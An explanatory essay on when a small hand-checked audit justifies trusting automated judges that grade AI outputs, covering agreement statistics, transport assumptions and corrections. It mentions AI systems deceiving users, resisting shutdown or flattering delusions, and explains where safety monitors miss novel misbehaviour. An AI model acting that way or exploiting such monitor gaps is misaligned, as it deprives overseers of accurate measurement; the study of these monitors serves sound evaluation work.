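# When checking a few cases by hand justifies trusting automated measurement of AI systems

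## How automated judges are checked, and the inference drawn from the check

An automated judge is a program that grades the output of an AI system in place of a person. Most are large language models that take a transcript and grading instructions and return a verdict, such as "harmful" or "harmless", or a score from 1 to 10. Others are smaller classifiers trained on labelled examples, or ensembles that pool the votes of several models. Researchers use judges to count how often an AI system helps with a dangerous request, deceives its user or resists shutdown. Before relying on those counts, they usually compare the judge's verdicts with human verdicts on a small number of cases. This check can justify trusting the judge on cases that nobody has read, but only with further assumptions.

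Evaluations of AI systems can produce more output than people can read. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model, OpenAI ran Astra and an earlier model on the same 54,218 coding tasks. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of the earlier model's. At five minutes a run, one person would need about four and a half working years to read both models' runs, and this was one of many comparisons in the document. Hiring experts to read them would cost even more. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) calls the cost of human grading one of the main bottlenecks in evaluation. RAND, which published that work, says its best automated grader costs several orders of magnitude less than even non-expert people. Average errors across the automated graders ranged from 9 to 25 percentage points.

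### The usual check

A validation starts from a rubric, a written statement of what counts as harmful (or deceptive, or unhelpful). One or more people apply it to a set of cases, called the audit set. Their verdicts, called the human labels, are the reference for the comparison, although people can be wrong too. The judge grades the same cases, and the researchers calculate how well its verdicts match the human labels. They then use the judge to grade the target population, all the cases the measurement is supposed to describe.

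*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) describes the common version of this routine, in which experts rate a convenience sample (cases that were easy to get) and researchers treat good agreement between the judge and the experts as grounds for replacing the experts. The paper adds that researchers seldom justify the sample size. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), once a judge is in use, most projects treat its output as the truth or adjust it with rules of thumb, such as asking the judge the same question in several wordings.

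The amount of hand-checking varies widely between studies. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) had three experts label each of 1,994 question-answering cases and compared 54 judges with them. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a study of bias in chatbots, had annotators score 198 outputs, all from one model, GPT-4o mini.

Suppose people label 200 responses and an automated judge grades the same 200 to check how well its grades match their labels.

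| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human label: harmful | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Human label: harmless | 4 | 176 | 180 |
| Total | 12 | 188 | 200 |

Prevalence is the true share of harmful cases, here 20 of 200, or 10%. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of harmful cases that the judge flags, here 8 of 20, or 40%. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful cases it misses, here 60%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that the judge passes, here 176 of 180, or about 98%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, here about 2%.

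Raw agreement is the share of all cases to which the judge and the humans give the same label. Here they agree on 8 harmful and 176 harmless cases out of 200, or 92%. Agreement is high even though the judge misses most of the harmful cases, because most of the 200 cases are harmless. A judge that passed every case without looking would reach 90%.

Cohen's kappa is meant to correct for the agreement two graders would reach by chance if each kept to their own overall rate of flagging. In the example, chance agreement is 0.06 × 0.10 + 0.94 × 0.90, or 85.2%. Kappa is the gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain, (0.92 − 0.852) / (1 − 0.852), or 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

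Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, measures how closely the judge's ordering of the cases matches the humans', with 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. It is 0.48 for the table, though researchers mostly use it for graded scores. It does not measure whether the two sets of scores are at the same level, so a judge that always gave half the human score would correlate perfectly with the humans but never reach a cut-off of 7 out of 10.

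A judge's overall agreement with human raters can be a poor guide to its sensitivity. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) tested a benchmark developed by their employer, the mental-health company Spring Health. Three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, as kappa does, and can take more than two raters. The clinicians reached 0.77 among themselves, and the main judge reached 0.81 against their consensus. Of the four judges in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest alpha, 0.82, but the lowest sensitivity to behaviour with "high potential for harm": it caught 82 of 106 instances, or 77%. GPT-5.2 had an alpha of 0.78 and caught 90, or 85%. Those differences in alpha are within sampling error, but anyone who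 chose a judge by alpha would still have picked the one that missed the most instances.

### Bloom

Bloom, a tool that Anthropic released in December 2025, is a typical example from safety research. A researcher describes a behaviour, and Bloom generates scenarios that might provoke it, runs them on the model under test and has a judge score each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The main metric is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

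In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) checked the judge against 40 hand-labelled transcripts. They deliberately chose transcripts from across the range of scores, covering a variety of behaviours, target models and settings. This was not a random sample, and including clearly low and clearly high scores makes a good rank correlation easier to reach. They labelled the transcripts after they had finished designing the judge's instructions, which is good practice because nobody could tune the instructions to those labels. Of the 11 candidate judges they tested, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest Spearman correlation with the hand labels, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. In the figures Anthropic published with its announcement, the weakest candidate scored 0.23.

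Forty cases give only an imprecise estimate of a correlation. The standard approximation puts a 95% interval of very roughly 0.7 to 0.93 around the 0.86, and it assumes a random sample, which this was not. Choosing the best judge on the same 40 cases also inflates its score. If eleven judges all had a true correlation of 0.80 and differed only by independent chance, the best of them would show about 0.88 on average. The inflation in Bloom is probably smaller, since most of the candidates were not close to the top. Gupta and colleagues also note that they had refined the instructions during development on the mistakes of the two models that ranked highest, which gave those models an advantage.

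The researchers care more about the ends of the scale than the whole of it, because the elicitation rate depends on a cut-off. They report that Opus 4.1 and the human labels agreed best on low and high scores, which is reassuring if few transcripts score in the middle. But a cut-off of 7 falls where "medium" becomes "high", so transcripts near 6 and 7 can change the rate if the judge is a point too harsh or too lenient. The few large disagreements came from borderline behaviour and from transcripts full of technical jargon. The researchers saw no systematic error in these disagreements, but it would have been hard to detect one in so few cases.

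Besides using the 40 labels, the team tested Bloom on versions of Claude that had been secretly instructed to behave oddly, each in one of ten ways. Bloom distinguished nine of them from the ordinary model. The tenth was instructed to promote itself, but the ordinary model did so about as much. So Bloom can detect large differences that were deliberately introduced.

Anthropic then published results for 16 models on four behaviours, with three suites of 100 transcripts for each pair of model and behaviour. Opus 4.1 scored all 19,200 transcripts.

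Company system cards tend to give less detail about their graders. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives more than most about one of them, a monitor that rates the misbehaviour of coding agents from 0 to 4. On 21 real transcripts that staff had labelled as severity 3, the monitor's recall was 97.6%. OpenAI ran it ten times on each transcript, which shows how consistent it is, but the sample is still only 21 cases. The text gives no matching figure for false alarms. For another grader, the GPT-4o model that scores answers for gender stereotypes, the card reports only that its ratings are "consistent with human ratings".

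### From the check to the claim

To get from 40 transcripts to a statement about 19,200, or from 21 to a whole company's coding traffic, four premises have to hold.

1. The judge matches the human labels on the audited cases.
2. The human labels measure what matters.
3. The judge errs in the same way on the cases that nobody audited.
4. The error that remains is small enough for the decision at hand.

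Validation reports usually give evidence for the first premise only, and the value of that evidence depends on which verdicts the researchers compare. Some pipelines combine several small decisions into one final label, and *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) points out that this label can be wrong even when most of the small decisions are right. Its researchers therefore had raters check the final labels, which are used to compute the published metrics.

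The second premise is about the labels themselves. High agreement between a judge and humans does not establish that they are rating the same thing, or that it is the right thing. It adds little if a judge gives consistent answers or two judges agree. For *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models go along with research misconduct, two judges gave the same decision on 96.3% of some 20,500 responses, and the researchers still had three people label 1,000 of them. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) states that "reliability does not imply validity". The guidelines accept a single human labeller only where the judgement rests on widely accepted theory and involves little conflict of values, which excludes much of AI safety. Spring Health's clinicians were experienced and worked from a detailed rubric, yet their most common disagreement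 was one calling a response best practice and another calling it potentially very harmful.

The third premise concerns the cases that were not audited, so labels on the audited cases cannot establish it alone, however many there are. The premise can take several forms, some much more demanding than others, and there are reasons to doubt the simplest. The *SciIntBench* audit covered 200 responses for each of five ways of framing the request, and agreement was lowest for covert prompts. In the Spring Health study, the main judge's alpha was 0.92 on conversations with one chatbot and 0.71 on those with another, though there were only 30 conversations with each.

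OpenAI tested something close to this premise. It took transcripts of known kinds of misbehaviour, deleted the relevant kind from the monitor's instructions and ran the monitor again, to imitate misbehaviour nobody had thought of. It found that 95% of the severity 3 cases would still get at least a 2, but fewer than half would get a 3. Since staff mainly review transcripts rated 3 or 4, most misbehaviour of a new kind could go unread. OpenAI says it is building further stages to alert people to unusual cases with lower ratings.

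The fourth premise can't be assessed until someone specifies the decision, because a judge can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another. People mostly use these numbers to rank systems, report a level, track change or check whether a system meets a threshold.

### What the number is for

A judge can make many errors and still rank systems correctly, provided it errs in similar ways on each of them. In Anthropic's results, Claude Opus 4.5 had an elicitation rate of 0.00 for delusional sycophancy (going along with a user's delusions) and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 0.88. The judge's errors would have to differ greatly between the two models to reverse that order. On self-preferential bias, most of the GPT models fall between 0.53 and 0.61, so a modest difference in how accurately the judge scores each model could change their order.

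Suppose system A produces harmful output 10% of the time and system B 8%. The invented judge catches 40% of A's harmful outputs, as in the table, but 70% of B's, perhaps because B is blunter. With specificity unchanged, the measured rates are 6.0% for A and 7.6% for B, so the safer system looks worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind in real data from a benchmark of exam questions. Applying one set of error estimates to both models can produce such a reversal, with high apparent confidence in the wrong answer.

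Reporting a level asks for more, because even an error that is the same everywhere distorts it. The rate that a judge reports is

prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity),

which gives 6% in the example, where the truth is 10%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) illustrates the bias with a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Such a judge would credit a model that is right 20% of the time with 42%, and one that is right 90% of the time with 84%. The order is safe and both levels are off, in opposite directions.

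*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) used an automated judge to label each field of AI-written bibliography entries separately. A human annotator rechecked 521 of those labels, and kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.67. The judge was systematically harsher than the annotator on the entry's type and its DOI, the code that identifies a publication. Counting only the 94% of fields that a program could settle without any judge raised every model's accuracy and left the ranking unchanged.

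Rates are hardest to estimate when they are low. OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's conversation turns would count as potential breaches of its harassment policy. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless turn in a thousand would give a higher rate, 0.1%, even if there were no breaches. OpenAI warns of "sometimes significant biases" in these estimates.

A constant error in the judge matters less when tracking change over time because it partly cancels, though it also shrinks the measured change. With the judge in the table, a true fall from 10% to 5% is measured as a fall from 6.0% to 4.1%. But tracking requires the judge to stay the same, and developers keep improving theirs. The Astra card warns that policies, graders and datasets evolve, so readers should generally not compare its scores with those in earlier cards. Between cards, OpenAI also increased the kinds of misbehaviour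 its monitor looks for from 6 to 11, which can produce more flags even if a new model behaves exactly as its predecessor did.

Clearing a threshold means showing that the true rate is below some limit, so missed cases are the errors that matter most. If a developer had promised not to release a model with more than 8% harmful output, the judge in the table would measure 6% and the model would pass, although its true rate was 10%. Monitoring also uses thresholds when a score determines whether a person reads a transcript. OpenAI's monitor did very well on clear severity 3 transcripts, but it gave a score of 3 or more to only 69% of the 63 transcripts that staff had labelled as borderline. If people mostly read transcripts that score 3 or above, the 69% is a better guide than the 97.6% to what they will miss.

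## What must stay the same for an audit to transfer

Anyone who extends an audit to unread cases assumes that the judge errs in the same way on those cases as on the audited ones. "In the same way" can mean at least four things, and each leads to a different calculation. The same audit and verdicts can give a harmful output rate of 1% or 14.5%, depending on which meaning is right.

### Two worlds with the same data

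Suppose a team audits a judge on English transcripts only, then runs it on 100,000 transcripts, of which 10,000 are in Swahili. The judge flags 300 of the Swahili transcripts as harmful. The true share of harmful Swahili transcripts could be 3%, if the judge is right about every one, or 97%, if it is wrong about every one. The team would have the same English labels and the same verdicts in both cases, so no calculation on those data could distinguish them.

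The second world is far-fetched, but milder versions are plausible. The judge might be right about its 300 flags and miss another 500 harmful transcripts, which would make the true rate 8%. To rule that out, the team has to label some Swahili transcripts or assume something about how the judge handles Swahili. Otherwise it can only report a range for the overall rate. Since Swahili makes up a tenth of the total, that range would be ten percentage points wide even if the team knew the exact rate for the rest.

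Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, give a short proof of the same point. Their judges output a probability that an answer is correct, and the paper asks whether one can repair those probabilities for a new kind of task using labelled cases from an old task and unlabelled cases from the new one. Suppose all the new cases look identical, and the share of correct answers is either 0.25 or 0.75. A repair procedure receives the same input either way, so it returns the same number, which must be wrong by at least 0.25 in one of the two scenarios.

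Adding more labels of the kind already audited doesn't show that an audit transfers to the target cases. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used a 288-row audit to correct a comparison on 300 target cases, and got an interval of −0.146 to +0.197 for the difference. According to the paper, a larger audit would have narrowed that interval, but applying the audit to the target cases would still have relied on an unsupported assumption.

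*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) defines a quantity as identifiable under some assumptions if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and agree on the data also agree on the quantity. The two Swahili worlds agree on the data but disagree on the rate, so the rate is not identifiable until some assumption excludes one of them. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers usually list "threats", the things that might go wrong when a result is applied to a new setting, but seldom state the conditions under which it would transfer. They say researchers prefer "to declare threats in public and make assumptions in private" because explicit assumptions attract criticism.

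A transport assumption specifies which feature of the judge's error is the same in the audit set and the target population. An example is "the judge's sensitivity is the same in Swahili as in English", which a reader can dispute or check. A warning in a validation report that "the judge may not generalise to other languages" only identifies a threat, because it doesn't specify which feature must stay the same.

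### Equal average error

The simplest transport assumption concerns an average. Score each case 1 if the human label is "harmful" and 0 if not, and score the verdict in the same way. The residual is the human label minus the verdict, so it is +1 for a harmful case that the judge missed, −1 for a false alarm and 0 when the two agree. The assumption is

average residual in the audit = average residual in the target.

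If the average residual is the same in the audit and the target, the analyst can add it to the share of cases that the judge flags in the target. Statisticians call this the difference estimator. When auditors draw their cases at random from the target, the assumption holds apart from sampling error. For any other audit, the judge's average error has to stay the same from one set of cases to another. That is plausible for some graded scores, for instance if a judge scores everything half a point too harshly.

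It is much less believable for yes-or-no verdicts. There the average residual equals

prevalence × (1 − sensitivity) − (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity),

which is the share of cases that are missed harm minus the share that are false alarms. Prevalence appears in both terms. If harm becomes rarer, misses become rarer and false alarms slightly more common, so the average residual changes even though the judge treats every harmful and every harmless case exactly as before.

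### Equal meaning of a verdict

Another possibility is that a flag means the same thing in both places:

P_audit(harmful | flagged) = P_target(harmful | flagged)

P_audit(harmful | passed) = P_target(harmful | passed)

The bar means "given", so the first line is about the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful. To estimate the rate in the target by conditional calibration, the analyst multiplies the flagged share by the first probability and the passed share by the second, then adds the results.

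Auditors can make this assumption true by design. If they draw half their sample at random from the target's flagged cases and half from its passed cases, the audit will contain far too many flagged cases, but each flagged case will still be as likely to be harmful as one in the target. Without such a design, transcripts that get the same verdict must be just as likely to be harmful when they come from a new model or a different month.

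An audit's estimate of the share of flags that are correct usually doesn't transfer when the prevalence of harm changes. If a judge flags 5% of harmless cases, most of its flags are right when half of all cases are harmful, but nearly all are false alarms when almost no cases are.

For graded scores, the same assumption is that a score of 0.75 corresponds to the same true frequency everywhere. Afrin and Shihab construct a case in which it fails. In the audit, half the answers score 0.25 and half score 0.75, and each score matches the fraction of those answers that are correct. In the target, the distribution of scores is the same and half the answers are still correct, but the answers that score 0.75 are correct a quarter of the time and those that score 0.25 are correct three quarters of the time. Comparing only the averages would show no change, although every score had become misleading.

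### Equal error rates, and the Rogan–Gladen correction

The third assumption reverses the order of the conditioning:

P_audit(flagged | harmful) = P_target(flagged | harmful)

P_audit(passed | harmless) = P_target(passed | harmless)

For an audit to transfer, the judge's sensitivity and specificity must be the same on the target as in the audit. A blood test, for example, might react to infected blood in the same way in a town where 1% of people are infected and in one where 20% are. For a judge, the target's harmful cases must be as easy to recognise as the audit's, and its harmless cases no more confusing. An audit full of blunt requests for weapons advice will overstate the judge's sensitivity to subtle ones, and a target full of chemistry homework may produce more false alarms than the audit did.

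This assumption leads to a correction that W. J. Rogan and B. Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests. It starts from the earlier formula for the rate that a judge reports. Collecting the terms that contain prevalence turns that formula into

flagged share = (1 − specificity) + prevalence × (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

and solving for prevalence gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

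The numerator subtracts the share of cases that the judge would flag if none were harmful. The denominator, called Youden's J, is how much the flagged share would rise if every case went from harmless to harmful. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless cases equally often. For the judge in the opening example, J is 0.38, and the correction turns the flagged share of 6% into the true 10%. Dividing by 0.38 also multiplies any error in the numerator by 2.6.

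The correction can only rescale and shift the flagged share, so when the judge flags nothing, the estimate is zero or less, whatever the true failure rate. This happened on one data set in *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for customer-transaction agents. If the judge caught a fifth of the failures there, as it did elsewhere in the study, flagging nothing across many cases would be good evidence that failures were rare. But the judge would also flag nothing if it couldn't detect the failures in that data set.

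Equal meaning and equal error rates are easy to confuse because both describe how verdicts relate to the truth. If a judge makes mistakes, both can hold only when prevalence is the same in the audit and the target, so someone who thinks prevalence has changed can't assume both.

### One audit, several answers

For example, an audit might have 100 harmful and 100 harmless cases. If the judge flags 90 of the harmful cases and 5 of the harmless ones, its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.95. In the target, the judge's error rates are the same, but only 1% of cases are harmful. The judge therefore flags 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 5.85% of cases, and most of these flags are false alarms.

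*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues) lists five estimators and the assumption behind each. The paper deals with correct answers, but the same algebra applies to harmful ones. The table restates the list and adds the result each estimator gives here.

| Estimator | Calculation | What has to hold | Estimate (truth: 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge | Flagged share in the target | The judge's two kinds of error cancel out in the target | 5.85% |
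| Audit only | Share of the audit that humans labelled harmful | Same prevalence | 50% |
| Difference | Flagged share in the target plus average residual in the audit | Same residuals | 8.35% |
| Conditional calibration | Flagged and passed shares in the target, each times the audit's share of harmful cases among them | Same probability of harm given the verdict | 14.5% |
| Rogan–Gladen | Flagged share corrected with the audit's sensitivity and specificity | Same probability of the verdict given the truth | 1.0% |

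In the audit, humans found 50% of cases harmful and the judge flagged 47.5%, so the average residual is +2.5 points. Adding that to the judge's rate of 5.85% in the target gives 8.35%. The estimate should have gone down instead, because false alarms outnumber missed harmful cases in the target. The correction raised it because the audit had so many harmful cases that the judge missed more of them than it raised false alarms.

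Conditional calibration does worse. In the audit, 90 of the 95 flagged cases and 10 of the 105 passed cases were harmful. Applying those proportions to the target gives 0.0585 × 0.947 + 0.9415 × 0.095, or 14.5%. Most of that estimate comes from the passed cases, about a tenth of which were harmful in the audit because half of all audited cases were harmful. Rogan–Gladen gives (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85, which is exactly 1.0%.

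If specificity in the target is 0.93 instead of 0.95, because its harmless cases are slightly more confusing, the judge flags 7.83% of cases. An analyst who doesn't know about the change still uses 0.95, and Rogan–Gladen gives 3.3%, more than three times the true rate. If specificity were 0.97 instead, the estimate would be −1.3%, which most people would report as zero. A fall in sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.60 would only lower the estimate to 0.65%. Specificity has the larger effect because it applies to the 99% of cases that are harmless, while sensitivity applies only to the 1% that are harmful.

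Even with specificity at 0.93, Rogan–Gladen is closer than the others, but only because the example nearly satisfies its assumption. Suppose instead that the auditors had drawn 95 flagged and 105 passed cases at random from the target, and found 90 and 10 of them harmful. They would have the same four numbers and the same flagged share of 5.85%. But the harmful shares among flagged and passed cases would now carry over from the audit to the target, so the true rate would be about 14.5%, and the judge would catch only 38% of the target's harmful cases. Rogan–Gladen's 1.0% would be too low by a factor of 14. An analyst can't tell from the numbers alone which situation applies. They have to know how the cases got into the audit, or have some other reason to think that one relation is stable and another is not.

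If the auditors draw at random from the whole target, every correction in the table estimates the right value, and the choice between them depends on precision. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that, under this condition and in large samples, Rogan–Gladen is less precise than the difference estimator. Rogan–Gladen, the correction that copes with a change in prevalence, is therefore a relatively poor choice when nothing has changed.

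### Equal error among similar cases

All three assumptions treat the target as a single mass. A weaker one compares like with like. It starts from measured features of each case, such as its language, length and topic, along with the judge's verdict:

P_audit(harmful | features) = P_target(harmful | features)

The audit and the target may contain different mixtures of cases, but cases with the same features, such as long Swahili transcripts that the judge passed, must be equally likely to be harmful in both. Machine-learning researchers call a change in the mixture alone covariate shift. Transfer also requires overlap, which means that every combination of features in the target must have had some chance of appearing in the audit.

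Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026) state the two conditions in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*. Among cases with the same features, whether a case gets labelled must be independent of what its label would be, and the probability of being labelled must stay more than some fixed margin away from both zero and one. In one of their examples, a social media company labels comments only from selected accounts, such as those with many followers. If comments of a certain kind have a one-in-ten chance of being labelled, each labelled comment stands for itself and nine others. It therefore gets a weight of ten in an estimate for the whole platform and nine in an estimate for the unlabelled comments.

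Suppose an audit has 160 short transcripts and 40 long ones, while 80% of the target's transcripts are long. The judge misses four harmful cases among the short transcripts and four among the long ones, and raises no false alarms. Without weighting, the share of missed harmful cases is 8 of 200, or 4%. Matching the target's mix requires a weight of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, for each short transcript and 0.8/0.2, or 4, for each long one. With these weights, the share is 8.5%.

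That estimate depends mostly on 40 transcripts. The effective sample size, a standard measure, is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, which here is about 62. The 200 labels are therefore about as informative for this estimate as 62 labels from a sample that already had the right mixture. If the audit had included no long transcripts, there would be none to weight, and the analyst would face the Swahili problem again.

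Choosing the features involves a trade-off. If they include the entire text, the first condition almost always holds, since raters with the same rubric should label the same transcript the same way regardless of its source. But then overlap fails, because hardly any transcript appears twice. Overlap is easy to achieve with a few coarse features, such as language and length, but long English transcripts from two models may differ in ways that affect the judge.

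Afrin and Shihab encountered the overlap problem when they used eight judges on eight English-language tasks, from mathematics to summarisation, and tried to transfer corrections for the judges' stated probabilities from each task to each of the others. They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a probability and the outcome, where lower is better. In an artificial test with overlap, reweighting cut the score from 0.324 to 0.256, about as well as weights computed from the true distributions. Between real tasks, the score was 0.362 with or without reweighting. A simple classifier could typically tell the two tasks' questions apart perfectly, so no case from one task resembled the other task more than its neighbours did, and the weights were almost equal. The resulting effective sample size of 23.9 out of 24 was a sign that reweighting had failed, even though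 such a high value looks excellent.

Correcting a judge's probabilities worked more reliably with a few labels from the new task than with labels from the old one. Afrin and Shihab fitted Platt scaling, a two-parameter correction, on either labels from the old task or 16 labels from the new one. The correction made the probabilities worse than the judge's raw ones in 34% of transfers when fitted on old-task labels, and in 12% when fitted on new-task labels. Most of the judges were small, each task had 40 questions, and the reference labels came mainly from rules such as exact match and unit tests rather than from people.

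*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) adds characteristics of the human raters to the features. Crowdworkers may be younger than the people who will use a healthcare chatbot, and some may decline to rate the most disturbing content, so the collected ratings can differ from those the intended users would give across all the content. The method trains a model to predict human ratings from the features and the judge's rating. It averages the predictions over the target, then adds the reweighted average of the model's residuals on the labelled cases.

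A doubly robust estimate can be accurate if either its predictions or its weights are good. If the predictions are good, the residuals average zero and the weights hardly matter. If the weights are good, the reweighted residuals cancel the predictions' errors. Either way, the estimate depends on people with the same characteristics rating the same kind of content in the same way in both populations. Double robustness protects against a badly fitted model but not against a failure of this transport assumption. Guerdan and colleagues also warn that weights estimated from text can be extreme, which makes simple reweighted averages very variable.

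### Drawing where two populations differ

Which of these assumptions is plausible depends on why the audit and the target differ. Pearl and Bareinboim developed a way to show such reasons in a diagram. They study transportability, which concerns when a causal finding from one population can be applied to another. In their main example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, the researchers can average the age-specific effects, weighting each by the share of New Yorkers that age.

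Suppose the trial recorded language skill instead of age, and skill levels in New York differ from those in Los Angeles. Skill is related to age but doesn't influence the treatment's effect. If skill levels differ because the two populations differ in age, the Los Angeles result needs adjusting. If the populations have the same ages but New Yorkers learn the skill earlier, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, and reweighting it by skill would introduce an error. The recorded data can be identical in both cases, so the researchers need to know what caused the difference in skill.

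A selection diagram records that knowledge. It has an arrow from each cause to its effects, and a square pointing at every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two populations. Leaving out a square means claiming that the variable arises in the same way in both. The missing squares matter most, because nothing transfers if every variable has one.

Pearl and Bareinboim's examples are mostly medical, but the same kind of diagram can be drawn for an automated judge with only four variables: the prompt, the response, the truth (the label people would give under the rubric), and the judge's verdict. An arrow runs from the prompt to the response, and arrows run from both to the truth and to the verdict. No arrow joins the truth to the verdict, because the judge is given the prompt and response but not the human label.

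A square goes at the prompt if the users differ, and at the response if the model under test differs. One goes at the truth if the raters are new or the rubric has been revised, and at the verdict if the judge has been updated or given new instructions.

A team commonly keeps its judge and rubric and tests a new model, so the only square is at the response. For any given prompt and response, the truth and the verdict arise as before. This supports equal error among similar cases, with the whole text as the features, but not equal sensitivity. Sensitivity is an average over all the harmful responses in a population, and the new model may produce harmful responses of a different kind.

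A different diagram implies equal error rates across populations. In it, harm shapes the text, the text determines the verdict, and the only square points at harm, so the populations differ only in how common harm is. This diagram fits a disease that causes the same symptoms everywhere but is more common in some places. It would also fit a judge if two populations drew from the same pools of harmful and harmless outputs in different proportions.

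Suppose a judge makes more mistakes on long transcripts in the audit because those transcripts come from more complicated tasks, and the new model writes longer transcripts. The error rate from the audit needs adjusting if the new model's tasks are more complicated, but if the model is simply wordier, reweighting by length will predict errors that don't occur.

### How far Rogan–Gladen survives a shift

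Lee and colleagues recommend Rogan–Gladen largely because it "remains unbiased under distribution shift between the test and calibration datasets". In their simulation, true accuracy stays at 50% in the test dataset and varies from 25% to 75% in the calibration dataset (the audit), while the judge's error rates are identical in both. Rogan–Gladen stays unbiased throughout, but the difference estimator and conditional calibration become biased as soon as the two accuracies differ.

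That result is correct, but it covers only one kind of shift. The simulation changes only prevalence and holds sensitivity and specificity fixed, as Rogan–Gladen requires. The experiment on real data uses human votes between chatbots, split at random into audit and target sets a hundred times, so it contains no systematic shift.

Lee and colleagues defend the assumption of equal error rates by pointing out that people normally use the same judge and prompt on both sets. In a selection diagram, that is a reason to leave out the square at the verdict. But equal sensitivity also requires the harmful cases to be equally recognisable in both sets, which using the same judge can't ensure. In an appendix, Lee and colleagues accept that response length, style or prompt type could change the judge's error rates. They suggest estimating the rates separately for groups such as short and long responses,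 then combining the corrected results. This method assumes equal error rates only among similar cases, which is more believable, but it needs enough labels in each group.

Correcting a judge's scores can make them much less accurate if its error rates differ between models. Fiedler reports an example from exam questions, with answer keys as the reference. On the biology questions, the judge Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of correct answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 74.6% of those from Gemma 3. Fiedler estimated the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers and used them to correct both models' scores, as a team might when a new model arrives and there is no budget for new labels. Gemma's true accuracy was 76.6%, but its raw score from the judge was 69.9% and its corrected score was 24.4%. Gemma was 4.8 points better than Qwen, but the raw scores put it 12.7 points behind, and the corrected scores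 put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero.

The bias has a simple form. When an analyst borrows error rates from somewhere else, the estimate is off by

[prevalence × change in sensitivity − (1 − prevalence) × change in specificity] / J,

where each change is the target's value minus the borrowed one, and J belongs to the borrowed rates. Applied to the example with 1% harm, where specificity fell by 0.02, it gives 0.99 × 0.02 / 0.85, or 2.3 points, which is the difference between 1.0% and 3.3%.

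A more sophisticated formula still has to divide by J. Fiedler shows that when analysts reuse one model's labels for another, PPI++, a refined version of the difference estimator, stays unbiased only if it becomes the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Estimating the error rates separately for each model removes the assumption that they carry over, but on the biology questions the resulting interval for the difference ran from −0.64 to +0.53.

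Afrin and Shihab's results suggest that moving between real tasks seldom changes prevalence alone. They tried a related correction that adjusts for a new prevalence without target labels, assuming that correct and incorrect answers each keep the same distribution of scores. It helped in a simulation where only prevalence changed. Between real tasks, it made the judges' probabilities worse than the raw ones in 49% of transfers. It was also the only method they tried that had a higher average error than no correction, though the interval for the average difference included zero.

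Even small differences in error rates can make a corrected comparison wrong. On Fiedler's mathematics questions, Mistral Large's J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, a difference small enough to be chance. The two models were nearly tied, with Gemma 0.3 points ahead. The Rogan–Gladen correction with Qwen's error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval from 3.0 to 15.6 points behind, which excluded a tie.

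## Which cases get audited, and which cannot be

Two audits with the same number of labels can support very different claims, depending on how the auditors chose the cases. Auditors who draw 200 transcripts at random from a target of 100,000 can use them to estimate how the judge does on all 100,000. If they instead take the 200 that are easiest to get, they need a transport assumption, which is that the judge's performance on those transcripts carries over to the full target.

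### Four ways to choose the cases

Suppose a judge has graded 100,000 transcripts and flagged 2,000. In a simple random audit, every transcript has the same chance of selection, so the auditors can estimate any rate. But 200 random transcripts would include only about four flagged ones, which is too few to show how often a flag is right.

A stratified audit divides the target into groups, called strata, and samples cases at random from each. The strata can be languages, models or the judge's verdicts. Drawing 100 flagged and 100 passed transcripts gives the auditors plenty of flags to check, but they then have to weight each group's results by its share of the target.

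Flagged-only audits are a by-product of monitoring, because staff mostly read what the monitor flags. If 95% of the 2,000 flags are right, at least 1,900 transcripts are harmful, but nobody has read the other 98,000. Such an audit can still compare two judges on the same transcripts. If the first judge has 1,900 correct flags and the second has 2,850, the second's sensitivity is 1.5 times the first's, even though both sensitivities are unknown.

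| Audit | Share of flags that are right | Sensitivity, specificity and prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random | Yes, but from few flagged cases | Yes |
| Stratified by verdict | Yes | Yes, after weighting |
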